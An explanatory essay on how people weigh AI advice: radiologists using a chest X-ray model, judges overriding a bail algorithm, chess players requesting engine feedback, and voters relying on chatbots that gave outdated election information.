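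Akbulut and colleagues followed 992 people through five daily conversations about relationships, with either a chatbot that had information about them or one that did not. How competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly with repeated use, whether or not it was personalised. The researchers asked participants whether they regretted what they had told the chatbot, but not whether they regretted acting on its advice. To find that out, researchers would have to offer AI advice to a random half of a group facing the same kind of decision, then ask everyone at least a year later whether they would make the same choice again.

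## Professionals and deployed systems

Professionals who use AI have years of training and often know things about a case that the AI doesn't, which could help them decide when to follow its advice. Economists have studied this most closely among radiologists, who diagnose illness from X-rays and scans, and among American judges, who decide whether to release people awaiting trial.

### Radiologists and chest X-rays

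Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists diagnose past patients from Stanford's hospital system. The experiment tested an early AI system, a 2019 image-recognition program called CheXpert, and its results first circulated in 2023. Radiologists saw the chest X-ray in every case. In some cases they also saw the AI's probability that each condition was present, in some the patient's clinical history, in some both, and in some neither. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and never received clinical histories.

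Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with five experienced chest specialists. The specialists read every case, and a condition counted as present if their average probability for it was above 50%.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given one patient with a condition and one without, it would assign the higher probability to the patient who had it 85% of the time. The best possible combination of the AI's probability and a radiologist's own reading would have done so 88% of the time, so complementarity was possible.

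When radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the average gap between their own probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, but they became no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4%. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference and the participants did about as well as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients.

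The average is made up of two opposite effects. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. Someone who combined the information correctly would never do worse on average with more of it.

### Two mistakes in combining the evidence

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule. She starts with the odds from her own reading and multiplies them by the strength of the AI's evidence:

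odds after advice = (own odds)^*d* × (strength of AI evidence)^*b*

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI is to give its figure for a patient with the condition than for one without it, comparing only patients whose X-rays the radiologist reads the same way. For the ideal reasoner, *b* and *d* are both 1. In the version of the model that best fitted the radiologists, *d* was 0.88 and *b* was only 0.26.

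The low value of *b* means that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 10%, and the AI's prediction is ten times more likely if the patient has the condition than if not. Her odds should rise from 1/9 to 10/9, a probability of 53%. With the estimated weights, they rise only to about 0.26, a probability of 21%. The median radiologist treated a missed condition as twice as bad as a false alarm, which makes a follow-up worthwhile when the probability is above one third. A radiologist with those preferences would therefore not recommend a follow-up at 21%, even though the correct probability justifies one.

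This mistake alone can't explain why the AI made some diagnoses worse, because a radiologist who makes it still moves her estimate in the right direction. But radiologists also treated the AI's figure as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray, and that mistake can explain the worse diagnoses.

Suppose 10% of all patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance at 30%, and then the AI gives 20%. Suppose also that, of 100 patients she rates at 30%, the AI gives 20% for 40, and 10 of those 40 have the condition. She should then lower her figure to 25%. Instead, with the estimated weights, she raises it to 37%. The AI's 20% looks like a second warning because she compares it with the usual 10%, even though she has already taken the shadow into account. Her new figure is above the one-third threshold, so she recommends a follow-up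 that she would rightly have left out without the AI.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 22.5% of readings, treating the AI's evidence as independent of the radiologist's own led the radiologist in the wrong direction. In those readings, access to the AI increased the average error by about 4 percentage points. For the same reason, the best weight to give an AI's numerical estimate depends on how correlated its errors are with the person's.

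The researchers leave open whether radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of the AI. They had told participants how the AI compared with radiologists in earlier tests and had shown them its output for fifty example patients. Afterwards only 16% thought it inaccurate. Participants thus had good reason to give it substantial weight, so automation neglect looks like under-reliance by the expectation-based standard. Neglecting the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own is easier to excuse. Radiologists knew that the AI used the same X-ray, but they would have needed many cases with their own reading, the AI's figure and the right answer side by side to work out how large the overlap was.

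Among the radiologists whose accuracy the researchers could compare with and without the AI, 48% were more accurate with it. Experience didn't reliably predict who improved, but Martin's *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) found larger gains among radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy.

If radiologists can't learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital might do better to divide cases between them and the AI than to show every radiologist the AI's figures. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best division for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs. Even if missing a case were so harmful that radiologists' time hardly mattered, the AI alone would decide about half the cases, and radiologists would decide most of the others without seeing its figures.

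### AI in daily hospital use

A more recent study, *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026), tracked over 100,000 scans of current patients, read by nearly 400 radiologists, while a hospital system introduced software to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists agreed with the software 84% of the time when it reported a clot and 97% of the time when it reported none. The share of reported clots they rejected fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year.

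The change may mean that the radiologists learned to trust a good system, or that they stopped checking it. Suppose 15 of every 100 reported clots were false alarms. A radiologist who rejected 30 of the 100 must have dismissed at least 15 real clots, while one who rejected 12 must have accepted at least 3 false alarms. The second radiologist could have done much better than the first, but the 12 reports she rejected could also all have been real clots. The rejection rate alone therefore isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Nor does agreement with the system show that a radiologist relied on it, since she may have seen the clot herself.

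Where radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the software hadn't found, both found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. Many of the original diagnoses may therefore have been wrong. But treatment may have dissolved some of the clots, and doctors don't choose at random whom to scan again.

The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, but readings did not get slower and patient mortality did not change. This is somewhat reassuring, but mortality is a crude measure of how well people read scans, because most patients survive and many deaths have other causes.

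Records like these at least show what radiologists did, which they may not report accurately. In experiments for *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), experienced professionals said they relied more on an AI when its recommendations were easier to understand, but they did not rely on it more.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

A judge who keeps someone in jail before trial never learns how that person would have behaved if released, whereas a radiologist can sometimes check a diagnosis against a later scan. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between 2016 and early 2020. The law there allowed judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. An algorithm scored that risk from facts such as age and criminal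 record, and recommended release or detention. It was a simple points system, far cruder than current AI. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

A judge may overrule the algorithm just because she is stricter or more lenient than its designers, which is not evidence of how skilled she is. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm using that judge's release rate for both. If she released 80 of every 100 defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores.

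Suppose 16 of the 80 people the judge released missed court or were arrested again, a failure rate of 20%. The algorithm would also have released 80 people: 70 whom she released, 12 of whom failed, and 10 whom she detained. Nobody knows whether those 10 would have failed if released, which economists call the selective labels problem. The algorithm's failure rate would be 15% (12/80) if none of them failed and 27.5% (22/80) if all of them did, so it could be better or worse than the judge's. In the real data, these two extreme assumptions put the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm anywhere from 0% to 98%.

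Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by comparing judges. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone whose score was below a given level, and their cases show roughly how that whole group behaves when released. Where no judge was that lenient, the researchers extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%. The method depends on that extrapolation, but several ways of doing it gave similar results.

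By this estimate, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The better and worse judges overruled the algorithm about equally often, at similar levels of risk and for defendants who looked alike on paper. The groups therefore differed in how well they chose which decisions to overrule. The better judges seem to have made good use of information that the algorithm lacked, and in a survey they gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances. The worse judges gave too much weight to weak signs such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence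 while on release.

A judge would find it hard to learn whether she does better or worse than the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to show this, and she sees when people she released fail but not when people she detained would have behaved well. If she knows only that nine in ten of her colleagues do worse than the algorithm, then under the expectation-based standard she should follow its ranking by default, even though she might be the exception.

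Employers may face the same problem. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, in which hiring managers who often overruled recommendations made worse hires.

### Chess players who ask for feedback

Judges receive a recommendation in every case, but many people decide when to consult an AI. On Lichess, a free chess website, players can have a very strong engine point out their mistakes after a game. This feedback can affect a player's skill but not the result of that game. *Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) examined about 403,000 games that 52,000 people played against computer opponents, where the researchers could be fairly sure who had requested the analysis.

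Players requested it for 15% of games. They requested it more often after winning (21%) than after losing (11%), although players can usually learn more from a loss. Stronger players were more willing than weaker ones to look at their losses.

The more losses players had analysed, the more accurate their later moves were, while analysing more wins was associated with slightly worse play. This doesn't prove that feedback on losses helps, because players who study their defeats are probably also keener to improve. Suppose 100 keen players gain 20 rating points a month and 100 casual players gain 5, whether or not they use the engine. If 80 of the keen players and 20 of the casual ones use it, users gain an average of 17 points and non-users 8. The engine appears to add 9 points a month, although it had no effect. A larger sample wouldn't remove this self-selection bias.

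Riedl and Bogert tried to correct for this using two factors that affect whether a player uses the feature: whether the player had discovered it yet, and how many games other people analysed that day, which falls when the service is down. After the correction, neither kind of feedback affected skill. They conclude that motivated players would have learned just as much by other means.

That conclusion depends on how good the correction is. Players discover the feature by using it, and keen players may do so sooner, so discovery may also reflect motivation. Das and Chernova avoided this problem by randomly assigning chess players to different kinds of help, and found that hints with full reasons did improve later play. The two results are compatible, because people may learn from good explanations when an experiment provides them but rarely seek them out on their own.

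Self-selection can also distort a user's own view of an advisor. Someone who asks an AI only about easy problems will find it nearly always right, and someone who saves it for the hardest ones may conclude it is useless.

### What a user can find out about reliability

Chess players can check an engine's advice against thousands of published games, and engines have beaten the best humans for years. A person who asks an AI a practical question usually has much less evidence for judging the advice.

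NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports a test by Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that put voters' questions to seven widely used AI products before the November 2026 American elections. In October, 13.9% of answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have caused a voter to miss a deadline or a required step. Claude gave wrong or outdated information in a third of its answers, Copilot in a quarter and ChatGPT in a tenth. Claude once gave registration deadlines for Michigan that were later than the real ones.

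Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had found comparable results through the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers.

These are among the most capable AI products available, and many of their users will have seen them do difficult work well. But a registration deadline can't be worked out by reasoning, because it depends on current local rules, and a system that relies on an old web page will get it wrong. A user who judges the chatbot by its help with her essays is using its record on one kind of question to judge another, which is Lange's domain mismatch. Her own experience won't correct her in time, because she may ask about registration once every two years and learn of the mistake only when she can't vote.

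Published tests can partly fill this gap, but they have to cover the product being used and the kind of question being asked. A ChatGPT user who relied on the overall error rate of 14% would be somewhat too suspicious, and a Claude user would be far too trusting. Tests also go out of date. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that Google's AI replaced its written summaries with lists of links partway through the study, and more so for election questions than for others.

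Users can also compare advisors. In Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026), David Rand, who studies information science at Cornell, recommends putting the same question to several models and asking about any differences. If two chatbots are each wrong 14% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only about 2% of questions. But if half of each one's errors come from outdated pages that mislead both, that figure rises to about 7.5%. Users who treat agreement between two chatbots as independent confirmation make the same mistake as the radiologists.

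The state's official election website is a better check for voting questions. The AI platforms that States United tested directed voters there in less than half of nearly 1,000 answers. Looking up the deadline takes a couple of minutes. If missing the election would be as bad for a voter as losing $50, and 5.9% of answers could mislead her, the check is worth about $3. Skipping it is hard to justify for most people who want to vote, even though the chatbot's answer will usually be right.

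### What field data add and lack

In most experiments, participants have little reason to follow advice except that it might be right, but professionals may have other reasons. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail in Kentucky, where judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the predictions of risk stayed the same. Albright suggests that the recommendations changed the consequences of certain decisions for judges. A judge who releases someone on a recommendation can point to it if the person commits a crime.

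Elections have a similar effect. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova and colleagues found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to normal. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so the higher stakes made these judges follow the advice more often but didn't improve how they used it. Following the algorithm may have been a sensible way to keep their jobs, but the law required them to consider only the defendant's risk.

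Field data also cover decisions in which people have information the AI lacks. Many experiments remove this difference by showing both the same material. The minority of judges who beat the algorithm did so by using facts it never received. An experiment that gave the judges only the algorithm's inputs would not have shown this advantage.

Researchers who study deployed systems give up control over who gets advice and when. They can sometimes rely on an effectively random process instead, such as a court's rota for assigning judges, but no similar process determines which chess players are keen and which are casual. Researchers also lose the ability to check decisions against a known right answer. In Connect Four, a computer can show that a player was wrong to reject a move. For a detained defendant, researchers can only estimate what would have happened from how similar people behaved. Such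 estimates can support a conclusion about 62 judges as a group, but seldom about one judge's decision on one person.
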